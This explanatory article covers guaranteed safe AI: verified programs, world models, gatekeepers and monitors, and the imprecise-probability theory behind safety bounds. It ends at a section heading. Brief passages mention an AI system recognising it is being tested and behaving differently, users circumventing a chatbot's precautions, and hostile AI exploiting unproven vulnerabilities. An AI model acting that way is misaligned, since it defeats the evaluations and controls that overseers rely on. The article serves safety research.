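# Proving that AI outputs meet human safety goals: formal verification with imprecise probability

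## What a safety proof for an AI output consists of

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system's output (a program, a plan, or a controller that chooses actions from sensor readings) comes with a mathematical proof that the probability of serious harm stays below an agreed limit. A computer can check the proof. Researchers named the family in 2024, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been a leading funder. Nobody knows the exact probabilities of storms, equipment faults or human decisions, so the proof has to hold for a set of probability models rather than one best guess. The theory of such sets is called imprecise probability.

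### A proof about a program

Formal verification means proving, by mathematics that a computer checks, that a system has a stated property. A very small case already has all the parts. Suppose a program passes commands to a water gate, which can open anywhere from 0 to 100 percent:

```
def gate_command(x):
    if x < 0:
        return 0
    if x > 100:
        return 100
    return x
```

The property to prove is that the result lies between 0 and 100 for every whole number x. The proof has three cases. If x is below 0, the program returns 0, which is in range. If x is above 100, it returns 100, which is also in range. Otherwise, x itself lies between 0 and 100, and the program returns x. A checker is a small, trusted program that mechanically checks whether each line of such a proof follows from the code, or from earlier lines, by a permitted rule of logic or arithmetic. If the proof left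 out the case of x above 100, the checker would reject it.

A three-line argument covers every possible value of x, and testing would be a poor substitute even here. If x is a 64-bit number, it has about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Most programs are harder to verify, largely because they contain loops. For each loop, the prover has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true every time the program goes round the loop. Finding one that works can take ingenuity, but checking a proposed invariant is routine. Everything that follows depends on proofs being harder to find than to check.

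*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) used the difference to let an operating system safely run a program from an untrusted source. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) then set out the theory behind the method. The receiver publishes a safety policy. The producer derives from the program and the policy a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program complies, proves the formula, and sends the program and proof together. The receiver derives the formula again from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it, without relying on a signature or the producer's reputation. If someone tampers with the package, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. In one trial, network traffic filters in hand-written machine code ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a safe, interpreted language, because the proof made run-time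 checks unnecessary.

The policy behind these early proofs was modest and covered only what happens inside the computer. Appel and Felten (2001) describe it as limiting which memory addresses a program could read, write and execute.

### From the program to the world

The gate could be one of several in a dam above a town. An AI reads the water level, river conditions and the rain forecast, and proposes how far to open each gate over the coming hours. Releasing too little water before a storm may cause the reservoir to overflow, while releasing too much would itself flood the town. Keeping the reservoir empty would avoid most of this risk, but people want the water for drinking and electricity.

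The proof about `gate_command` still holds, but it doesn't show that the town is safe from flooding. A command of 100 percent is in range, and opening every gate fully at the wrong time could flood the high street. A proof about flooding needs a description of the river as well as the program.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2021) writes the classical verification task as M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M satisfies the property P. When M works inside something larger, the task becomes E, M ⊨ P, where E describes the environment, such as the traffic, roads and pedestrians around a self-driving car. For systems that learn from data, Wing adds a description D of the data, including data that nobody has seen yet. She argues that P should hold over a class of distributions that real-world phenomena could produce, but need not hold over every conceivable one. People must then trust E and D as well as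 the proof, because a flawless proof can still mislead if either description is wrong. Wing suggests checking such a description statistically, or starting with one small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, built their definition on the same split. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

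- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the part of the world that matters for safety. It should cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, err towards allowing too much.
- A specification, which is a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable, usually with a limit on the probability of harm. Ideally the limit comes out of collective deliberation.
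- A verifier, which produces the guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest cases it supplies a proof certificate, data that lets the checker confirm the claim much more cheaply than anyone could discover it.

For the dam, the world model relates rainfall, reservoir level and gate openings to the height of the river in the town. Some of the uncertainty is ordinary chance, such as how much rain falls from a given weather system. But nobody has a trustworthy probability for whether debris will jam a gate, or for what the operator of another dam upstream will decide to do. The specification might be that the river has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the top of the flood wall while the plan runs.

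The formal version of the definition makes room for this mixture. There, a world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next (a credal set, for example, which is a convex set of distributions). The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, the AI's rule for choosing actions. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The definition is somewhat looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, since it also admits estimates that approach a true bound only as computing time grows. In its strict form the final claim is

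for every model m in the set, P(harm under m, given the AI's output) ≤ p.

The words "for every" mean that a plan must stay within the limit under each model in the set, not just on average. Suppose the set holds two models of the river, and a plan floods the town with probability 1 in 100,000 under one and 1 in 2,000 under the other. Someone who gave the milder model 95% of the weight would compute an average of about 1 in 29,000 and approve the plan. Under the claim above, the plan fails because 1 in 2,000 is over the limit and nobody has shown that the harsher model is false.

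### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis that launched ARIA's programme, turns the definition into a procedure. A gatekeeper system lets an AI's output take effect only if the output's safety certificate has passed the check. Frontier AI does most of the labour. It helps experts write the world model and the specification, searches for proofs, and trains the controller into a form that makes proofs easier to find. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof or trained the controller. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the reason, which is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. People can therefore demand proofs even from an AI whose workings they do not understand.

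People still have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification. The checker is the easiest to trust, since Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code would be enough. Dalrymple (2023) proposes in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* that people audit the model and the specification and leave the plan to the checker, on the grounds that scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints. This seems right for the dam, because the equations for a river are easier for a hydrologist to review than a neural network that has learned to work the gates.

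Rejecting an output can also cause harm, however. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. A dam in a storm poses much the same problem, because leaving the gates as they are is also a decision. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, and a monitor that compares incoming observations with the world model and activates the backup when the two don't match.

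Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the principle well beyond one gate in front of one AI. Graphics processors would not run programs that lack a proof of compliance, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without one. They also expect most deployed programs to be ordinary code that AI has written or extracted from neural networks, because the insides of the networks themselves look too messy to verify. In Dalrymple's thesis, the controller remains a neural network, and the aim is to prove properties of it.

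### Five premises, and the case against tests alone

The argument for spending money and talent on all this needs five premises:

1. Tests cannot bound rare harms.
2. People, with help from AI, can build a set of models that contains the truth.
3. They can state harm formally.
4. People or AI systems can find the proofs, and a small program can check them.
5. The resulting systems are useful enough for organisations to adopt them.

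The first step in supporting the premise about tests is to calculate how many trials are needed. If the AI's plans have probability p of causing a flood in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a flood is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a flood, or about 47,000 if one flood occurs.

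Running 30,000 trials on the real river would take 82 years if each plan covers one day, or 30,000 years if each covers a yearly flood season. A simulator could run them in an afternoon, but the bound would then apply to simulated floods, and whether it carries over to the river depends on how well the simulator matches it. The simulator is itself a world model, and the tester may not have written down its assumptions.

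A test record without failures can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. "Probably" is rather weak here, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

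They worry more about conditions that change after the test. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the million test miles would then no longer represent real traffic. The gap between testing and use is wider for language models. Dalrymple's thesis notes that an evaluation covers a finite list of prompts, while users embed the model in programs that call it repeatedly in ways no evaluator tried. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A system might even recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly, in which case more trials of the same sort would add nothing.

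Engineers certify an airliner without testing 30,000 of them or proving a theorem about the whole aircraft. They rely on component tests, redundancy, safety margins and experienced judgement, which have made flying very safe. ARIA holds up passenger aviation and nuclear power as the standard for AI to reach. One tool engineers use is the fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure rates of parts into a failure rate for the whole. Say the dam has two independent water-level sensors and floods the town only if both fail. About 300 trials of each sensor without a failure support a bound of 1 in 100 on its failure rate, and multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000. This takes about 600 trials instead of 30,000, though at a slightly lower level of confidence, since both bounds have to be right.

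The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which is a claim about the world and not a test result. If the same flood debris can knock out both sensors, the probability of losing both could be anything up to 1 in 100. So the engineers' record is good evidence for combining tests with a model, and part of their judgement is knowing when a model applies. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures later fell below 0.4% per decade. That improvement came from a better theory of structures, without computer-checked proofs.

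The reply is weaker where an AI differs from a bridge. A large neural network cannot be divided into components with known failure rates. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect hostile AI systems to find and exploit whatever vulnerabilities a missing proof leaves open, whereas a river does not search for the weak point in a flood wall. The premise about tests therefore holds as long as it concerns tests alone, but it does not establish the claim in the subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper that provable safety is "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence. In the joint paper of 2024, they and their co-authors are more careful. They call for a quantified safety case that may draw on empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both, and they allow that researchers might instead extract an interpretable policy from an AI and prove things about that policy directly.

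### Where the other premises came from

Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", put forward early versions of the premises about models, harm and proofs in a December 2022 post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The post separates learning about the world and what people want from planning, and planning from acting. The joint paper credits a related scheme, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, with the idea of giving specification, problem-solving and checking to different parts of a system. The post's hypotheses include that people can train a world model they also understand, that some set of features of the world's future can stand in for safety, and that an algorithm can verify an AI's policy against both. Dalrymple adds that if any hypothesis is false, this would show before deployment, and the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe.

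This is convincing for the search for proofs, since the gate stays shut if nobody finds one, but it is less convincing for the models. If a set of models leaves out the truth, the certificate still passes every check, and the error may go unnoticed until the streets flood. The natural remedy is to widen the set. But as a reader notes in a summary under the post, the set must be wide enough that any harmful scheme looks harmful in at least one model, and narrow enough that some useful plan still passes. For example, a set that allows for a storm of any size rules out every plan for the dam.

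Small errors in a model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that provably meets its specification under a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps, the plan meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a one-day plan in hourly steps, an ε of 1 in 10,000 allows a failure probability of up to 0.24%, which is 24 times the limit for the town.

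Harm is hard to state formally, even for a dam. The specification above covers only the height of the river, so it would count a sudden release as a success even if the release drowned someone fishing from the bank, as long as the water stayed below the top of the wall. The difficulty grows with the scope of the AI's task. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that for a chatbot that must not give harmful advice, the formula would depend on a very detailed model of the world and on the word "harm", whose exact scope is disputed.

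One sceptic replied to Dalrymple's 2023 post that a realistic world model has too many states for existing methods, so a verifier must either skip some or lump them together and lose precision. Dalrymple agreed that precision would be lost but rejected the sceptic's conclusion. A bound from a coarse model can still be sound, meaning that it never understates the true probability under the full model, though it may be too loose to justify approving anything. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* said that these techniques could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, but it listed AI-written code and the measures that contain an AI among the things people might verify.

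The programme has changed its premise about adoption more than any other. The 2024 thesis expressed hope for a scientific consensus that would lead governments and companies to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. It estimated that along the way they would need to see economic value worth more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could offer. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann called timely international agreement on a gatekeeper "less likely" and moved the emphasis to verifying what AI produces, starting with cybersecurity. An organisation can adopt verified software for its own reasons, without waiting for its rivals to accept the same gatekeeper.

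## Imprecise probability: reasoning with a set of distributions

Proving a safety claim for every model in a set requires rules for reasoning with the whole set at once. We can introduce these rules with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If someone draws a ball at random, the probability of red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of black could be as low as 0 (if all 60 are yellow) or as high as 2/3 (if all 60 are black). Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used this urn to argue that many reasonable people make choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain.

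### Lower and upper bounds

A credal set is a convex set of distributions, each of which counts as possible. Convex means that if p and q are in the set, so is every weighted average λp + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1. For the urn, the credal set K contains every distribution that gives red probability 1/3, black b and yellow 2/3 − b, for some b between 0 and 2/3.

The lower and upper probabilities of an event A are the smallest and largest values that K allows:

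lower P(A) = inf { p(A) : p in K }

upper P(A) = sup { p(A) : p in K }

Here inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, or the bound that the values approach but never reach. The lower probabilities of all events determine the upper ones, and vice versa, because upper P(A) = 1 − lower P(not A). Black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. "Black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, even though neither colour has an exact probability on its own.

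Expectations work the same way. Under one distribution p, a payoff f has the expected value E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω), summed over the outcomes ω. Its lower and upper expectations are

lower E(f) = inf { E_p(f) : p in K }

upper E(f) = sup { E_p(f) : p in K }

A ticket that pays $90 for red and $30 for black has an expected value of 30 + 30b dollars, so its lower expectation is $30 and its upper expectation is $50. If a ticket pays 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise, its lower and upper expectations are the lower and upper probabilities of A.

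Adding the weighted averages to a set never moves these bounds, since an average of two expected values lies between them. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended credal sets from the 1970s on, included the averages because he held that someone torn between p and q should keep every possible compromise open, according to the historical appendix in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. But two events that are independent under both p and q may not be independent under their average. Suppose each event has probability 1/3 under p and 2/3 under q. The equal average gives each event probability 1/2 and gives both together 5/18, when independence would require 1/4.

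Ellsberg's argument turns on four bets, each of which pays $100 if it wins:

| Bet wins on | Expected payoff | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | $33 | $33 |
| black | $0 to $67 | $0 |
| red or yellow | $33 to $100 | $33 |
| black or yellow | $67 | $67 |

Many people prefer to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". If they were maximizing expected payoff under a single distribution, the first choice would mean they thought red was more likely than black. The second would mean the opposite, because yellow is in both bets and cancels out. Both choices do follow if people pick the bet whose lower expectation is greater. Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice rule out this pattern, made the same choices when Ellsberg tested him.

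The pattern is common in experiments, though some studies have found it less often than its fame suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) credits Al-Najjar and Weinstein with a rival explanation. People may suspect that whoever offers a bet has an advantage, and so avoid the bets that would be easiest to rig. The experiments alone therefore don't show that it is rational to reason with sets of distributions.

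### Prices and suspended judgement

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the bounds as buying and selling prices in a 1991 book that made "imprecise probability" the standard name. The lower expectation of a gamble is the highest price at which you would buy it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which you would sell it. You would pay nothing for a ticket worth $1 if the ball is black, and you would want at least 67 cents to sell one. At 40 cents you would do neither. Bruno de Finetti's older theory ruled this out by requiring anyone unwilling to buy at a price to be willing to sell at it.

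Walley's prices still have to be coherent, and the formal appendix in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives the conditions:

- lower E(f) is at least the smallest amount f can pay.
- lower E(f + g) ≥ lower E(f) + lower E(g).
- lower E(λf) = λ · lower E(f) for every λ > 0.

The urn shows why the second condition is an inequality. A $1 ticket on black is worth nothing to a buyer, and so is one on yellow, but the pair is worth 67 cents because one of them wins unless the ball is red. By the envelope theorem, buying prices meet the conditions exactly when they are the lower expectations of some credal set.

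Levi interpreted a credal set as suspended judgement. Someone may decline to name a probability after "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support one. A single distribution can't represent this, because at any price it gives at least one side of the bet a non-negative expected value. Defenders of single distributions reply that assigning a probability of 1/2 to a coin of unknown bias already suspends judgement, but a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses also gets 1/2. They can correctly point out that one more toss would change the first probability much more than the second, but this doesn't explain why anyone would rather bet on the tested coin.

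Both readings are about what a person should believe or pay. A safety proof also needs the set to contain the true distribution, or one at least as dangerous, and a set can match the evidence perfectly yet contain neither.

### What an average hides

The simplest way to avoid using a set of distributions is to put a prior over the possibilities and average. The urn has 61 possible compositions, from 0 to 60 black balls. If each gets a weight of 1/61, the average probability of black is 1/3.

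Suppose that drawing a black ball represents a harm, and that the agreed limit on its probability is 40%. As with the two models of the river, the average is within the limit, at 1/3, but some members of the set are not. The 24 compositions with 37 or more black balls exceed the limit, and the worst of them gives 67%. Under the prior that makes all 61 compositions equally likely, there is a 39% chance that the urn is over the limit. Another prior, which also treats black and yellow alike, supposes that someone chose the colour of each of the 60 balls by tossing a fair coin. The average is still 1/3, but the chance that the urn is over the limit drops to about 5%. If the urn is known to hold exactly 30 black balls, the average is again 1/3 and that chance is zero. The average alone is therefore not enough to check a safety limit.

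The single probability 1/3 might be enough for someone who trusts the prior and draws once, but it is not enough for several draws from the same urn. Treating three draws (with the ball replaced each time) as independent events of probability 1/3 gives a 3.7% chance of three blacks. Calculating the chance for each possible urn and then averaging with the equal-weights prior gives 7.5%, and an urn with 60 black balls gives 30%.

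So a prior over distributions is more informative than both its average and a credal set, provided there are grounds for the weights. Without such grounds, which weights count as equal depends on how one describes the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from climate models, where the time ice spends in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls, so equal weights on the times mean unequal weights on the speeds.

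One can also object that a set of distributions is still too precise, because its edges are exact. Using sets of sets could be a next step, but the encyclopedia's practical answer is that a model should be only as complicated as its use requires. The edges come from counting balls in the urn example, but somebody has to choose them for a river.

### Confidence intervals, belief functions and nondeterminism

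A 95% confidence interval differs from the range between a lower and an upper probability, though the two look similar. Suppose 300 draws from the urn, with replacement, produce 100 balls of each colour. A standard 95% interval for the probability of black is then about 28% to 39%. The 95% means that intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The range from 0 to 2/3 has no error rate, because it follows from what is known about the urn's contents and not from any draws. Engineers can build a credal set out of confidence intervals, but any proof that uses the set then depends on those intervals containing the true values.

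Dempster–Shafer theory assigns weight to groups of outcomes as well as to single ones. For the urn, red gets weight 1/3 and the group "black or yellow" gets 2/3, which is not divided between the two colours. The belief in an event is the total weight on groups that lie wholly inside it, so the belief in black is 0. The plausibility of an event is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, so the plausibility of black is 2/3. These match the lower and upper probabilities, and every belief function is the lower bound of some set of distributions. However, some sets of distributions have lower bounds that are not belief functions. Suppose all you know about another urn is that none of its three colours makes up more than half the balls. Each single colour then has a lower probability of 0 and each pair has a lower probability of 1/2. A belief function would have to put weight 1/2 on each of the three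 pairs, for a total of 3/2, but weights must add up to 1. Dempster–Shafer theory also has its own rule for combining separate pieces of evidence, which differs from conditioning.

In computer science, a machine is nondeterministic if its rules allow several next states and attach no probabilities to them. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) combines nondeterminism with ordinary probability in a small programming language. The command `bernoulli` draws from an urn with one ball marked true and one marked false. The command `knight` draws from a new urn, and the programmer knows only that it isn't empty. Ellsberg's urn combines the two kinds of uncertainty, since the chance of drawing red is 1/3 and otherwise the ball is black or yellow, with no probabilities given for either. A credal set can represent both kinds in one object, and Dalrymple named credal sets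 as a baseline for doing so in ARIA's April 2024 call for theory proposals.

The upper probability can depend on whether the open choice is made once or at every step. With one fixed urn, the sequence black, yellow, black has a probability of at most 4.4%, reached with 40 black balls and 20 yellow. If an opponent can change the mix of black and yellow balls before each draw, the upper probability rises to 30%.

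### Learning from evidence

The standard way to update a credal set is to condition every member on the evidence E and drop any member that gave E a probability of 0:

K given E = { p(· | E) : p in K, p(E) > 0 }

Suppose someone looks at the drawn ball and reports that it isn't yellow. Under the distribution that gives black probability b, the probability of red becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + b). Across the set, this ranges from 1/3 to 1, although it was exactly 1/3 before the report. If the ball had been reported as yellow, the probability of red would have dropped to 0.

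If a credal set starts too wide, evidence may barely narrow its range of probabilities. In the earlier example, 300 draws produced 100 balls of each colour, which strongly suggests about 30 black balls. But if the credal set includes every prior over the compositions, one of those priors puts all its weight on 59 black balls and one yellow. The draws are extremely improbable under that prior but not impossible, so conditioning does not change it. After the 300 draws, the probability that the next ball is black still ranges from 1/90 to 59/90.

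Walley accepted that someone who starts out completely ignorant will remain so, and recommended priors that assume very little instead of nothing. If every prior in the set gives each composition at least a one-in-a-million chance, that is enough for the same 300 draws to narrow the range to about 24% to 43%.

Narrowing the initial set doesn't always prevent a stranger effect called dilation, in which the range for an event widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Toss a fair coin, and write H for heads. Separately toss a second coin U, which lands heads with an unknown probability u anywhere from 0 to 1. A friend sees both coins and tells you only whether they match. For each u,

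P(match) = ½u + ½(1 − u) = ½

P(H | match) = ½u / ½ = u

P(H | no match) = ½(1 − u) / ½ = 1 − u

Before the friend speaks, the probability of H is exactly 1/2. Afterwards it can be anything from 0 to 1, whichever answer you hear, because you don't know how often U lands heads. A match would be good evidence for H if U nearly always landed heads, but against H if U nearly always landed tails.

The philosopher Roger White argued that this makes the theory defective, because if you know that your range tomorrow will be 0 to 1 whatever you learn, it should be 0 to 1 today. But White treats the range as the whole belief, and the two answers lead to different sets of distributions that have the same range. Each member of the original set gives H a probability of u after one answer and 1 − u after the other, and these average to 1/2, as probability theory requires.

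Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, add that evidence cannot dilate an event if the two are independent under every member of the set. In the example, the coins are independent of each other, but H and "match" are independent only if u = 1/2. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, later showed that Pedersen and Wheeler's general conditions for dilation are incorrect. The point about independence still holds, because conditioning on an independent event leaves each member's probability unchanged. Better knowledge of U also limits dilation. If u lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so does the updated probability of H.

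### When a plan comes apart

Dilation can still make your decisions inconsistent with your plans. Suppose you choose whichever option has the highest lower expectation, and you are offered a bet that wins $12 if the fair coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. Before your friend speaks, the bet has an expected value of exactly $1 for every u, so you plan to take it whatever you hear. But once you hear whether the coins match, the bet's lower expectation drops to −$10 and you refuse it, whichever answer you heard.

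You abandoned the plan you preferred even though nothing unforeseen happened, which is called dynamic inconsistency. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay up to $1 to stop your friend from talking. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with a familiar result for single distributions, that free information is worth having before a decision. One remedy is to settle on a whole plan at the start and keep to it. Another is to change how the set updates, as in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with sets of environments.

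### Elga's case for sharp credences

A credence, or degree of belief, is sharp if it is a single number. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people have only sharp credences, because there is no acceptable account of how they would act on a range. He grants that some evidence seems to call for a range. For example, if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, it is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

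Suppose your credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you bet A, which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Immediately afterwards they offer bet B, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know all this in advance, and you care only about money. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it must be irrational to refuse both. If your credence in rain were a single number h, you would never refuse both, because A is favourable when h is below 60% and B is favourable when h is above 40%. With the range, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If you may accept or refuse any bet whose expected values range from negative to positive, you may refuse A and then refuse B.

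Elga considers several ways to forbid this. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 45%, but that brings back the false precision that ranges were meant to avoid. You could narrow your credence to 60–80% after refusing A, but then you would change your opinion about rain without any evidence about it. You could plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that if you care only about money, B has the same possible payoffs whether or not you were offered A, so refusing A shouldn't oblige you to accept B. He rejects a rule against irrational sequences of choices for the same reason.

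In response to one reply, Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule of maximising the lower expectation escapes the argument if you look ahead. If you take A, you will then take B, since together they secure $5. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B and end up with nothing. You therefore take A. The drawback, as in the coin example, is that this rule can make you pay to avoid information.

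Other replies dispute the premises. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences are too strong and that refusing both bets can be legitimate. Pedersen and Wheeler object that Elga treats choosing step by step as equivalent to choosing a whole plan at once, which is valid for sharp credences but not for ranges. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats an imprecise credence as a case of vagueness. On a common view of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true under every way of making the vague term exact. Refusing both bets is irrational under every exact credence, so it would be irrational even though no exact credence is the right one.

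The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also by Seamus Bradley, goes further and says that a lack of good decision rules wouldn't make imprecise probability a bad model of belief. This is a fair point about belief, but it is little help to anyone who has to make a decision. Each way out of the argument means missing a sure gain, paying to avoid information, or making a choice that depends on offers already refused.

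A safety limit can still be based on a set of distributions even if Elga is right that a rational person's credences are sharp. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different sharp credences. A guarantee that has to satisfy everyone in a group must hold under each member's distribution. The set then represents disagreement within the group, and no member needs an imprecise credence.

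### Caution in decisions and in safety limits

Decision rules based only on the worst case can be far too cautious. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $1,000 if a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is black. If the urn holds even one black ball, the ticket's expected payout is about $11. The ticket is a bad buy only if the urn has no black balls, but that possibility makes its lower expectation −$1, so you would refuse it under such a rule. Ellsberg found that people are usually less extreme and act as if the worst outcomes were only somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. A rule that gives equal weight to the worst case and to a best estimate of 1/3 for the probability of black values the ticket at about $166 after subtracting its price.

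A specification of the form "upper probability of harm at most p" avoids much of this, because it limits which plans are acceptable without ranking them. Suppose two plans for the dam both keep the upper probability of a flood below 1 in 10,000. One saves two days' supply of water under every model. The other saves twenty days' supply on the best estimate but none under the driest model. Maximising the lower expectation of water saved would select the first plan. The limit permits both, so the operators can choose the second if they are willing to be optimistic about water, while still being cautious about floods.

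Elga's bets do show, however, that a gatekeeper needs to check a whole plan, including how the plan will respond to later observations. Suppose the harm is ending with less money, and the limit on its upper probability is 50%. That upper probability is 80% for bet A alone and 90% for bet B alone. A gatekeeper that checks the bets separately therefore rejects both, although someone who takes both cannot lose money.

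Checking the whole plan at the start also deals with dilation, because nothing the operators learn later changes the fact that the plan met the limit under every model when it began. But this is a weaker assurance than they might want during a severe storm. A plan could pass even if it is certain to flood the town in some storm, as long as the upper probability of that storm is 1 in 20,000 and the plan is nearly harmless otherwise. If the gatekeeper checks again when the storm arrives, it may find that every option breaks the limit, including leaving the gates alone. The specification then provides no way to choose between them, and choosing the option with the smallest upper probability of a flood would be a worst-case rule again.

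Such a limit still rules out every useful plan if the set is too wide, and modellers who fear blame for a missed danger have a reason to keep adding models. For ordinary forecasts, some scoring rules give forecasters their best expected score only if they report the probabilities they actually believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that produces a single-number score can do this for imprecise probabilities, so an organisation can't rely on such a score to reward modellers for reporting their sets honestly.

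## World models: which environments the proof must cover

Someone has to supply the set of models before anyone can check a plan for the dam against all of them. For anything the AI might do, each model must describe what could happen next in enough detail to tell whether the harm in the specification occurs. If the specification limits the height of the river in the town, the model must include that height, but it can leave out the fish population. Dalrymple and colleagues also want modellers to record where their assumptions hold, so that people can audit the model in advance and monitor it in use.

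### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The examples below apply their ranking to the dam.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A neural network learns to work the gates from old operating logs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network predicts river levels, but nobody can read how |
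| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | An AI proposes many sets of river equations, each with a probability, and hydrologists check that their own equations get enough credence |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Hydrologists review every line of a program that links rain, gates and river height |
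| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | A coarse river model provably allows every flow that the laws of fluid motion allow |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | `gate_command` always returns a number from 0 to 100 |

One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it. The ranking doesn't measure how much can be proved at each level. Level 5 ranks highest but suits only claims that don't depend on the world outside the program. Levels 3 and 4 are the natural candidates for a flood limit.

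*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that high predictive accuracy, which makes Level 1's trained simulators attractive, doesn't by itself show that a learned model is safe to rely on. Errors in the model's memory, for example, can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. A simulator can also be accurate on nearly every day of the year and wrong about a dangerous storm.

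### Sound over-approximation

A sound over-approximation is a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. The model links each real state to one or more coarse states. Suppose the real system can move from state x to state x′ in one step, and x is linked to the coarse state a. The model is sound if it always allows a step from a to some coarse state linked to x′. If the real step is random, the model's set of distributions must include one that matches it.

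Applying this condition step by step pairs every real history with a history in the model. If harmful real states are linked only to coarse states that count as harmful, the model's upper probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. Proving that the upper probability is below the limit therefore proves that the true probability is too.

Suppose a reservoir stands at 41.3 metres, its dam overflows at 44.5, and a storm raises the level by 0.2 to 0.9 metres an hour. After three hours the water can be at 44.0 metres at most, so the dam won't overflow. A coarse model might record only which one-metre band the level is in. An hour of rain can lift the water from some levels in a band into the next one, so the model has to allow a rise of one band every hour. After three hours it allows the band from 44 to 45 metres, which includes levels above the overflow point, so the proof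 fails even though the dam is safe. Half-metre bands double the number of states, but the highest band the model then allows after three hours is 44 to 44.5 metres, and the proof succeeds.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, makes the general point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. For instance, it can bound a temperature at 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. In the storm example, the proof covers any storm that raises the water by at most 0.9 metres an hour. Hydrologists have to establish whether storms stay within that bound, because no choice of bands can settle it.

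### People as a set of possible behaviours

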